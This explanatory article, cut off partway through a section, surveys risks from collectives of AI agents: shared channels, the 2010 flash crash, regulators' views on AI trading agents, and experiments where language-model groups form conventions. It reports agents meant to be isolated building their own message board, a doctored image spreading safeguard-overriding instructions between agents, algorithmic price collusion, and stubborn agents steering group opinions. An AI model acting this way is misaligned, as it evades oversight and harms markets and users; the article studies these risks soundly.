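# Risks from many AI systems that exchange information at machine speed and draw on shared knowledge

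## What a collective of AI systems is and how it shares information

A collective of AI systems is a group of models or agents whose behaviour depends on what they receive from one another. A model is a trained AI system. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns to produce text by training on a large body of text. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of its network affects the next. An agent is a running copy of a model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. One model can run as thousands of agents at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the high cost of training one model over millions of running copies.

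Researchers usually call a collective of AI systems a multi-agent system, and they study it as a whole because of emergent behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines this as behaviour of the whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and that nobody can deduce from them one by one. The paper calls a risk systemic when its consequences could reach a large part of society, as when a mistake in an AI-run power grid ends in a widespread blackout. Testing each agent separately would not rule out such a failure, because every agent might work as intended.

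Groups of people also show emergent behaviour, but Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI systems to be larger, because copies are easy to make, and to send and act on information faster. They also expect denser connections, since a general-purpose agent can interact with almost anything that has an interface. Much of the exchange then happens at machine speed, meaning too fast for a person to review each step before the next.

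### The channels

The simplest channel is the direct message. One agent writes text that, within seconds, lands in another agent's context, the working text that a model reads before it produces its next output. A message can spread beyond its original recipients because recipients pass things on. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others with networks of up to a million agents. A single doctored image set off instructions that overrode the agents' safeguards, and the instructions then spread from agent to agent through routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled every round, twenty rounds would be enough to reach a million agents, and ten more would reach a billion.

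A shared store is any place that many agents read and write, such as a message board, a common memory or a code repository. An agent can write an entry without knowing who will read it, and an agent that starts work a week later can still find it. One entry can therefore reach everyone with access as soon as they check the store. Agents may also create a store that nobody planned. In an incident at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation built a common message board.

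The open web is the largest store of information that AI systems share, and people read and add to it too. A page spreads more slowly than a message because a person or an AI system has to find it first, but any of them may do so, and the page's author cannot recall the copies. Hammond and colleagues report that by early 2025, language models had partly or wholly written a growing number of online news articles, often by rewriting existing ones.

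Text on the web may later become training data. This way of sharing information is slow, since the text has no effect until a developer trains the next model on it. But it reaches very widely, because every running copy of the new model then carries whatever the model retained from training. A claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what it rests on, is usually lost in training. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can also lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

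The last way to share information is to transfer or combine model weights directly, without using text. Copying a model's weights to another machine carries over everything the model has learned and takes only as long as transferring a large file. Developers can also merge what several copies have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. A well-known argument about the superiority of digital minds relies on this ability to merge learning.

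### Hinton's argument about identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, thinks digital systems can share knowledge better than any group of people. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explains that exactly the same model can run on physically different digital computers. A brain's connections work only in that brain, so they can't be copied to another. The same would be true of a computer that relied on the quirks of its own analog circuits. In both cases, the knowledge is lost with the hardware unless a younger system learns to mimic the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

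Identical digital copies have a short cut. Each of *n* copies studies different data and works out how its weights should change to absorb them. All the copies then make the average change:

new *w* = *w* + (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₙ) / *n*

Here *w* is a weight that all the copies share, and Δ*w*₁ is the change calculated from the first copy's data. If the calculated change is an increase of 0.03 for one copy and a decrease of 0.01 for another, both copies raise the weight by the average, 0.01. After the exchange they are identical again, and each has learned from data it never saw. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

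The abstract of Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 talk, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital systems as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their weights. A thousand words of plain English take up roughly 50,000 bits, so one round of averaging moves as much raw data as some 20 million messages of that length. Many of those bits will be redundant or noise, so the comparison is best read as a measure of bandwidth rather than of knowledge shared.

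The argument holds only if the copies are exactly the same model and somebody averages their weights. A connection in one company's network has no counterpart in a network that another company trained, so averaging the two would produce a network that doesn't work. Developers do the averaging during training, on their own machines, whereas agents at work generally have fixed weights and learn from one another by reading. Hinton's figures therefore describe how a model comes to know so much, not how agents from different companies share information when they meet on a website. Those agents exchange text, though still far faster than people do.

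Averaging also does not separate true information from false. An error that appears in most of the data remains after averaging, while a correct finding that appears in the data of only one copy among a thousand is reduced to a thousandth of its original strength.

Some evidence suggests that models need not be identical copies to share internal states, at least for passing single pieces of information. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, took the internal state that one model forms at a word and put it into a different model. In a typical trial, they gave the receiving model the words "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its state at "Germany" with the donor's state at "France". They converted the state using only a rotation and one overall scaling, fitted on fewer than 5,000 facts. Across 20 pairs of models, the receiver gave the donor's answer, here "Paris", in a median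 of 41% of trials. The rate was 55% when they swapped in the receiver's own state for "France", and at most 2.2% when they used random or shuffled rotations.

So different models arrange facts similarly enough for one to use another's states. But the tests covered 12 fairly small models doing simple factual recall, and the main test used only facts that both the donor and the receiver already knew. In a further test, the donor's state helped the receiver recall 18% of the facts that it stored but had failed to recall on its own. That is useful, but far less than two different models pooling what each has newly learned.

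### Two kinds of shared knowledge

One meaning of "shared knowledge" is the human writing that developers train models on. Hammond and colleagues note that the training data of the leading models overlap heavily and that a small number of similar models is likely to power many agents. Two agents can therefore share a bias or a blind spot without ever communicating. This leads to correlated errors, meaning that different models get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance.

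The other kind is material that agents add while they work, such as notes, code, test results and claims about what they have found. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collective's behaviour comes from the two kinds together. Earlier research on groups of learning programs mostly used programs that started with no knowledge. Agents that run on language models start with a great deal of it, including assumptions about social behaviour, and then adapt to what they read from others. The term "interactionist" comes from a long debate in psychology about whether a person's character or the situation explains what the person does.

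Ferrarotti and colleagues also give the process a compact form. At each step, agent *i* arrives at an internal state *h* from two inputs:

*h*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)

The term *e* is what the agent observes of its environment, and *d* is what it receives from the other agents, which depends on all their states one step earlier. The function *f* is the agent's own way of learning from both. Every agent therefore both sends and receives information.

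### Why repetition is not validation

The formula also helps explain how a group can become confident of something false. Suppose that nothing in *e* bears on a claim, because no agent has run the test or looked at the original document. Then only *d* is left, and each agent's belief comes from the others' beliefs. Agents can repeat the claim many times, and more of them can come to believe it, without any of them having compared it with ground truth, a fact about the world or the task that allows a direct check. A validated claim is one that has passed such a check or has a proof.

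Agreement among agents counts as evidence when they judge independently. If ten agents each judge a yes-or-no claim correctly four times out of five, and they judge independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2 to the tenth power, about one in ten million. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance is one in five. An observer who sees only ten matching verdicts cannot tell these cases apart without knowing where each verdict came from. Shared training data also make agents less independent, even when none of them copies another. A cascade occurs when each agent acts on what earlier agents did, so that one signal moves the whole group.

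Repetition can damage a claim as well as inflate it. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write ten factual questions about each. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Both models are now old, and a humorous rewrite may omit a fact, which is less serious than getting it wrong. Still, the details were lost without any attempt to deceive, and someone who read only the eighth version could not have told which ones had survived.

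### How groups of agents fail

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues give the broadest account of these risks. They distinguish three failure modes by the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one of the report's own experiments, two driving models had learned to make way for emergency vehicles, one by the American convention of pulling to the right and the other by an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

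Conflict arises when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. A standard example is fishing a lake until no fish are left. In a test by Piatti and others, even the most advanced language models of 2024 kept such shared resources from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Collusion is cooperation in settings where people want competition. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms around 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. This strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up.

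Seven risk factors can bring these failures about:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which can lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who has contact with whom, can change the behaviour of the whole group dramatically.
- Selection pressures: the ways in which people train agents and choose among them can favour undesirable behaviour.
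- Destabilising dynamics: systems that adapt to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops and become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises or build a reputation miss out on gains from cooperation.
- Emergent agency: harmless parts can combine into a whole with new goals or abilities.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents give attackers openings that a single system does not.

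The three failure modes concern goals, so they miss the case where a group wants the right thing and coordinates perfectly but is still wrong because all its members relied on the same bad claim. Hammond and colleagues recognise that some risks come from incompetence or vulnerability rather than from the agents' goals, and they discuss the spread of errors and correlated failures under the heading of network effects. For collectives that pool knowledge, network effects matter at least as much as the three failure modes.

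### What agents gain from one another

Hammond and colleagues say that they leave out almost all the upsides, while Ferrarotti and colleagues list seven expected benefits and set a risk beside each. Agents that learn from their peers should learn faster, especially where data are scarce. A group can solve problems that no single member has enough information to solve, and its members can specialise. Cheap agents could learn from more capable ones, which would help poorer institutions and countries, and simple systems might develop into strong ones. Ethical constraints could pass from agent to agent. A decentralised group can grow and adapt to new surroundings.

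Part of this is still a prediction, and some of it is based on how people learn, but experiments with an earlier generation of learning programs provide some support. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite work by Ndousse and others in which agents that trained alongside experts learned complex skills they did not learn when they trained alone. These agents then adapted to unfamiliar environments where experts were present.

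Most of the risks on the list come from the same mechanisms as the benefits. When agents learn faster from their peers, harmful behaviour also spreads faster. Pooling partial information makes the source of an error harder to find. As the collective grows, the interactions between agents become hard to understand, as the workings of each model already are. Cutting the channels between agents would remove the risks but also most of the benefits, so much depends on what happens to a claim after an agent posts it and before others act on it.

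That can only be settled case by case, by asking three questions. Through which channel did information spread, how fast and how far? How did the agents, or the people in charge of them, tell true claims from false ones, and did any part of the process check claims against ground truth? Could people intervene? The third question concerns human oversight, the ability of responsible people to notice what AI systems do, understand it and stop it in time. Any of these three steps can fail even when the others succeed. An operator may have a complete log but not understand it, or may understand it only an hour after the agents have finished.

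## The flash crash of 2010: trading programs reacting to one another in seconds

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point of this "flash crash", the Dow Jones index of large US companies was about 9% below its opening level, according to a law firm's summary, Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The trading programs of 2010 were far simpler than today's AI agents, and none used a language model. They still formed a collective, because each program reacted at machine speed to what the others had just done.

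Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They released their joint findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes those findings at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the market where the crash began. The joint report drew partly on an early version of this research, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

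### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Posner, citing *The New York Times*, names the company as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the market's total trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

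The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. Long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought too. Arbitrageurs profit from price gaps between markets, so they bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

The high-frequency traders soon held as many contracts as they were willing to, and quickly sold about 2,000 of them as the price fell further. They also began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

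By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. Offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the other 40,000 as the price recovered.

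Individual shares were slower to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, and there were almost no buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the plunge.

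An essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites the crash as a precedent for harmful interactions between AI agents and puts its cost at about $1 trillion. That figure is better read as the value that shares lost for some minutes, most of which they regained. People who sold near the bottom still lost money if their prices were not low enough for the exchanges to cancel the trades.

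### How volume passed for demand

The selling rule was a sensible way to avoid swamping the market, because heavy trading usually means that many buyers are around. On the three days before the crash, about 99 E-mini contracts changed hands per second. At that pace, selling 9% of volume would have meant roughly 530 contracts a minute, and the whole order would have taken more than two hours. On 6 May, volume was so much higher that the program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute while prices fell.

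Part of that volume came from contracts going round in circles. Suppose other traders exchange *U* contracts a minute on their own account, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If *S*ₜ is the number the program sells in minute *t*, then in the next minute it sells:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (*U* + *m* × *S*ₜ)

If *U* is 10,000 and each buyer keeps the contract (*m* = 1), sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, sales settle at about 1,960 a minute. With twelve changes of hands, sales never settle, and the program sells faster every minute. None of these cases involves additional buyers. The real market was more complicated because other people were selling too, but the calculation shows how a rule meant to limit the program's effect on the market could increase it.

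The programs could not detect from the market data that a few firms were repeatedly passing the same batch of contracts among themselves. Globex, the exchange's electronic platform, showed everyone the prices and quantities of trades and of the nearest waiting orders, but not who had placed them. A thousand purchases by a thousand investors would have looked the same. In a second feedback loop, programs sold because the price had dropped, and their selling made it drop further.

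Some investors had a view of what the companies in the index were worth that did not depend on the programs' trades, so they could recognise the E-mini as cheap. But they reacted more slowly than the programs, and for several minutes too few of them were buying.

### What the high-frequency traders did and did not cause

More than 15,000 accounts traded E-minis between 3 and 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues grouped them by trading behavior and classified sixteen as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, these sixteen made up about 34% of all E-mini trading.

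High-frequency traders did not start the fall, and they could not have absorbed it. As a group, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on 6 May or the days before. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The high-frequency traders also did not suddenly change their behaviour. The statistical link between price movements and their trades stayed much the same during the fall, but it changed for the slower market makers, the other firms that buy and sell all day.

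This doesn't entirely clear the high-frequency traders. Their sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with a further sharp drop. They also tended to trade just before prices moved. On the earlier days they accounted for about 34% of selling by traders who accepted a waiting offer to buy, but 55% in the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down. They were taking the remaining offers from slower traders, and they did the same on 6 May. Other buyers soon replace those offers on an ordinary day, but far fewer did so on 6 May, so programs that behaved as they always had could still make the price fall worse.

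People still disagree about the mutual fund's part in the crash. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program only posted offers for others to take and never accepted existing ones. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that the orders were split evenly between those with a price limit and those to sell at whatever price was available. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the fund's big order arrived.

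In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, with spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that others see selling pressure that isn't real. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The CFTC alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used can't show whether they did, because they contain only completed trades, and most of a spoofer's orders are never executed.

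But Sarao switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who later reconstructed the day's trading, thought he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. That seems right, although he may have made a fragile market slightly worse. Spoofing pays only because programs treat other traders' orders as information, and the crash exposed the same weakness.

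### Why a five-second pause was enough

As a safeguard, before executing a chain of stop orders, the exchange's computer checked whether the trades would move the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, the range was six index points in either direction, or about half a percent. If the trades would go beyond it, the computer stopped matching buyers with sellers. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day. The pause broke the loop because there were no new trades to react to, and it gave buyers time to come forward.

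Several features of the market made this possible. All E-mini contracts traded on Globex, so nobody could trade them elsewhere. The trigger was a price, which a computer can measure without anyone knowing why it is moving. The exchange also ran the matching computer, so it could stop every account at once without any trader's cooperation.

The timing of the recovery is consistent with the pause having caused it, though one event can't prove this. The price also rose while the mutual fund's program was selling its remaining 40,000 contracts, so the main problem seems to have been a temporary lack of buyers, which a pause can fix, rather than the amount of selling.

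A computer stopped the market that afternoon without a person deciding to, and the five-second pause would have been too short for anyone to understand what was happening. People had exercised oversight beforehand, by choosing the price range and giving the computer the power to act. Regulators took almost five months to publish the official explanation.

US shares trade on many competing venues, and in 2010 these had no common rule for pausing trading in a single share. The worst trades of the flash crash happened in the stock market, some of them after the E-mini futures contract had begun to recover. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule to halt trading in an S&P 500 share on every US venue if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

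### What regulators expect from trading agents

The Bank of England has returned to this problem several times since 2025, now with AI agents in mind. The worry is that agents built on the same few language models might all sell in response to the same news, even without copying one another. How likely that is depends partly on how similar the models are.

The Bank of England's warnings about AI in financial markets grew stronger within about a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but he named herding as a possible one, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In March 2026 the Financial Policy Committee judged that the risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more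 work on agents in payments and markets, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*. In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. She raised the possibility of market-wide "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She thought it unrealistic to keep a person involved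 in every action an agent takes.

Adoption figures support both her reassurance and her caution. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. Of the financial firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they don't show how many of these agents trade. In November the Bank's committee still thought firms were making only limited use of agents in systemically important functions.

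A firm could test its own agent carefully and still miss the danger. Reed, Austria and colleagues point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that the developer of a model, the companies that adapt it and the firm that uses it each know only part of its risks. A bank is even less likely to know which models its rivals' agents run on.

### Whether any test supports the concern

Experiments so far have given mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models into simulated markets of a kind economists have long used to study price bubbles among people. In some of these markets, several different models traded against one another. The models generally kept the price near the asset's fundamental value (the worth of its expected payments) and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. In herding games, language models have also relied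 mostly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people do, although instructions to maximise profit can lead them to herd.

That counts against the simplest version of the worry, that AI traders will chase one another's trades. But the market experiment also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's. This does no harm while the shared strategy is a good one. If all the agents misread the same event, however, fewer traders would be left to take the other side, and a lack of buyers made the 2010 crash so steep. The experiment did not test that situation, because its market was calm and had a known fundamental value.

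The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running a more direct test, *Project Logos*, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers compare them with agents that follow fixed rules. According to a BIS outline, the project aims to find out what makes the agents behave alike, whether they amplify shocks under stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament, Breeden said that the Bank of England's testing would focus on herding that could deepen a selloff, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The events of 2010 make it plausible that agents built on common models would deepen a crash, but no experiment has yet confirmed it.

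Exchange halts would still stop AI agents from trading on the exchange, however capable the agents were. Halts would not help with another danger the Bank's committee raised in November, that agents could move customers' deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators would have little time to respond. Deposits leave through many banks and payment systems, so there is no single price to watch and no single computer that can stop all the transfers.

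## Experiments in which groups of language models settle on a convention

In an experiment, researchers can vary only the contact between agents, whereas investigators of the flash crash had to work out afterwards which of many influences had moved the price. Several teams have run such experiments by having groups of language models choose between equally good options, such as two letters of the alphabet. If all the models in a group end up choosing the same letter, they have formed a convention, an arbitrary pattern that everyone follows because the others do, like driving on the left.

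### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group without a leader comes to share a word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. In each encounter, two agents drawn at random pick a name from the same list, usually of ten letters, without seeing each other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each then learns what the other chose.

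Each agent remembers only its own last five encounters. Its instructions describe a game between two players and don't mention a wider group, so no agent is trying to get the whole group to agree.

Most of the experiments used 24 agents, all copies of one model. The models, all old by now, were Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first the agents rarely matched. Several names were about equally popular for a while, and then one became dominant. With every model except Llama 2, all the agents used the same name by about round 15, where a round is long enough for each agent to have had one turn on average. Groups of 200 needed a similar number of rounds.

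In a version with only two names, Llama 3.1 agents kept a name after a first successful match 99.4% of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3% of the time. This habit led the agents to a convention because a name that happens to be slightly more common produces more matches, so more agents keep it and it becomes more common still. This cascade occurs even though each agent sees only its own few encounters.

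### A group preference that no single agent showed

In the two-name version, Llama 3.1 picked M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials when it had no history to go on, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups settled on M, rather than about half settling on each letter as one would expect.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to how agents reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M on its third turn 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent went back to Q only 45% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. By the third encounter agents were choosing M 56% of the time overall, and this lead grew because agents tended to keep whichever letter had matched.

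The preference was therefore in the model all along, but it appeared only after certain histories, so a test of an agent with no history would miss it. A more thorough test could find it. A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups. With two words and a memory of five encounters, there are only 1,365 possible histories, but an agent that reads pages of text from other agents has far too many to list.

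The follow-up used four models and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his", although the models' individual tendencies were nearly identical.

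Group size affected how consistently groups settled on the same word. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of simulated groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but the luck averages out in a large one, where a slight bias in the model decides the outcome every time. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who sees varied results with ten agents can't assume that results with a thousand will vary too.

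### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a name, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always played the other name, and counted how many it took to make the whole group switch.

| Model | Groups (of 40) that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
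| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

An earlier experiment with people put the tipping point at about 25% of the group. For the language models it ranged from zero to 67%, which is a majority. Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on Q drifted to M without any push. The most alarming figure, one agent out of 48, comes from only three runs, with agents that remembered three encounters instead of five. That agent was also pushing the group towards the name the group favoured anyway, whereas overturning the favoured name took six agents.

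So there is no general number for how many hostile agents a group can tolerate. Someone who wanted to steer a group would do best to look for a convention it holds only weakly.

### The majority rule

In the naming game, agents learn about the group one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia showed each agent every other agent's choice at once. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the procedure. A group starts evenly split between two meaningless labels. One agent at a time, picked at random, reads a list of all the other agents with their current opinions and chooses which opinion to support. It has no memory, does not see its own previous opinion, and gets no reward or instruction to agree.

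The group's state is the majority's margin *m*, the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is close to:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

The function tanh traces an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the majority influences an agent's choice. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at very high β it always follows the majority. The formula fitted nine of the ten models, which came from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against small majorities. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

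Suppose 60% of a group holds the first opinion and 40% the second, so the margin *m* is 0.2. If β is 2, tanh(0.4) is 0.38 and the next agent picks the first opinion with a chance of 69%, which is more than 60%, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, tanh(0.1) is about 0.10 and the chance is 55%, so the majority tends to shrink towards an even split. The threshold is β = 1 because tanh(β*m*) is almost the same as β*m* for small margins, so a small margin grows only if β is greater than 1.

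A growing majority may still stop short of unanimity. Near full agreement, each agent that chooses again dissents with a probability of roughly *e*^(−2β). At β = 2 that is just under 2%, which leaves about one dissenter in a group of 50 but 18 in a group of 1,000. The smaller group will therefore soon reach unanimity by chance, which the larger group will almost never do. In a group of *N* agents, the expected number of dissenters falls below one when β is greater than half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

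This would limit group size even if β stayed constant, but for most models β also fell as the group grew. Because of these two effects, each model has a critical group size above which full agreement is practically unreachable. De Marzo and colleagues estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. More capable models generally had larger critical sizes. The researchers compare these sizes with the 150 to 300 people who can hold together as an informal group, although people in such groups know one another and the agents only read a list of letters.

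### Why the pull weakens in large groups

A later test suggests that the critical size has more to do with how models read a list of opinions than with social behavior. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on six models, including much newer ones. Every model followed a strong majority at any group size, but some responded less to a weak majority when the list was long. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion along with the list, β stopped falling and the critical size disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, both recent reasoning models, showed no critical size even without the totals.

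De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation and doubted it, because models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list. Itkin likewise found that GPT-4o could tell which opinion was more common when that was the only question. The two results are compatible if GPT-4o can count but doesn't do so carefully when someone asks for its own opinion. The naming game points the same way. Llama 3 agents reached agreement there in groups of 200, far above their critical size in the other experiment, and they never had to read more than five encounters. (They also earned points for matching, which must have helped.)

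If Itkin is right, large groups of current models can't be relied on to split into factions on their own. A website that displays vote counts gives every agent the kind of totals that removed GPT-4o's limit.

### Groups that get stuck

Real choices are rarely between meaningless letters. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social. Its formula adds a term *h* for the model's own leaning, so the chance of picking the first opinion is ½ {1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]}.

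Agents can lean towards one opinion while the majority holds the other, and the group does not always switch to the opinion they lean towards. For example, when β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks the opinion it leans towards 69% of the time, and the group will normally settle on that opinion. But if nearly everyone starts with the other opinion, the formula predicts that the group will settle with about 94% still holding it, and it can stay that way for a very long time.

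In simulations, groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% of the agents started out favouring biological sex classification, almost every group settled on that. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups settled on renewables from any starting point. Gemma groups could get stuck on the opinion they usually disfavoured in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the ChatGPT model. The researchers call this collective misalignment, by which they mean only that a group went against its usual preference. They did not judge which opinion was right.

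The most troubling result for human oversight is that a group kept the opinion pushed by stubborn agents even after those agents were removed. The team had added 35 of them to a group of 50. That is a large number for a group of this size, but the researchers calculate that for some opinions fewer than 10% would be enough. An operator who found and removed the stubborn agents would therefore not have undone their influence, and none of the remaining agents would show anything unusual when questioned alone.

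### Honest agents with real evidence

In all these games, agents share their choices but not their reasons. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), Stein, Cruz and colleagues at the University of Groningen and elsewhere tested whether agents that exchange evidence do better. They simulated 100 idealised reasoners, not language models. Each one updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and none of them lied.

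The world is in state A or state B, and the true state is A. Each of the 100 agents begins with one observation and knows how reliable it is. The average reliability is 59%, so about 41 agents start with an observation that points to B. If all the observations were equally reliable and every agent saw all of them, a split of 59 to 41 would make each agent more than 99% sure of A.

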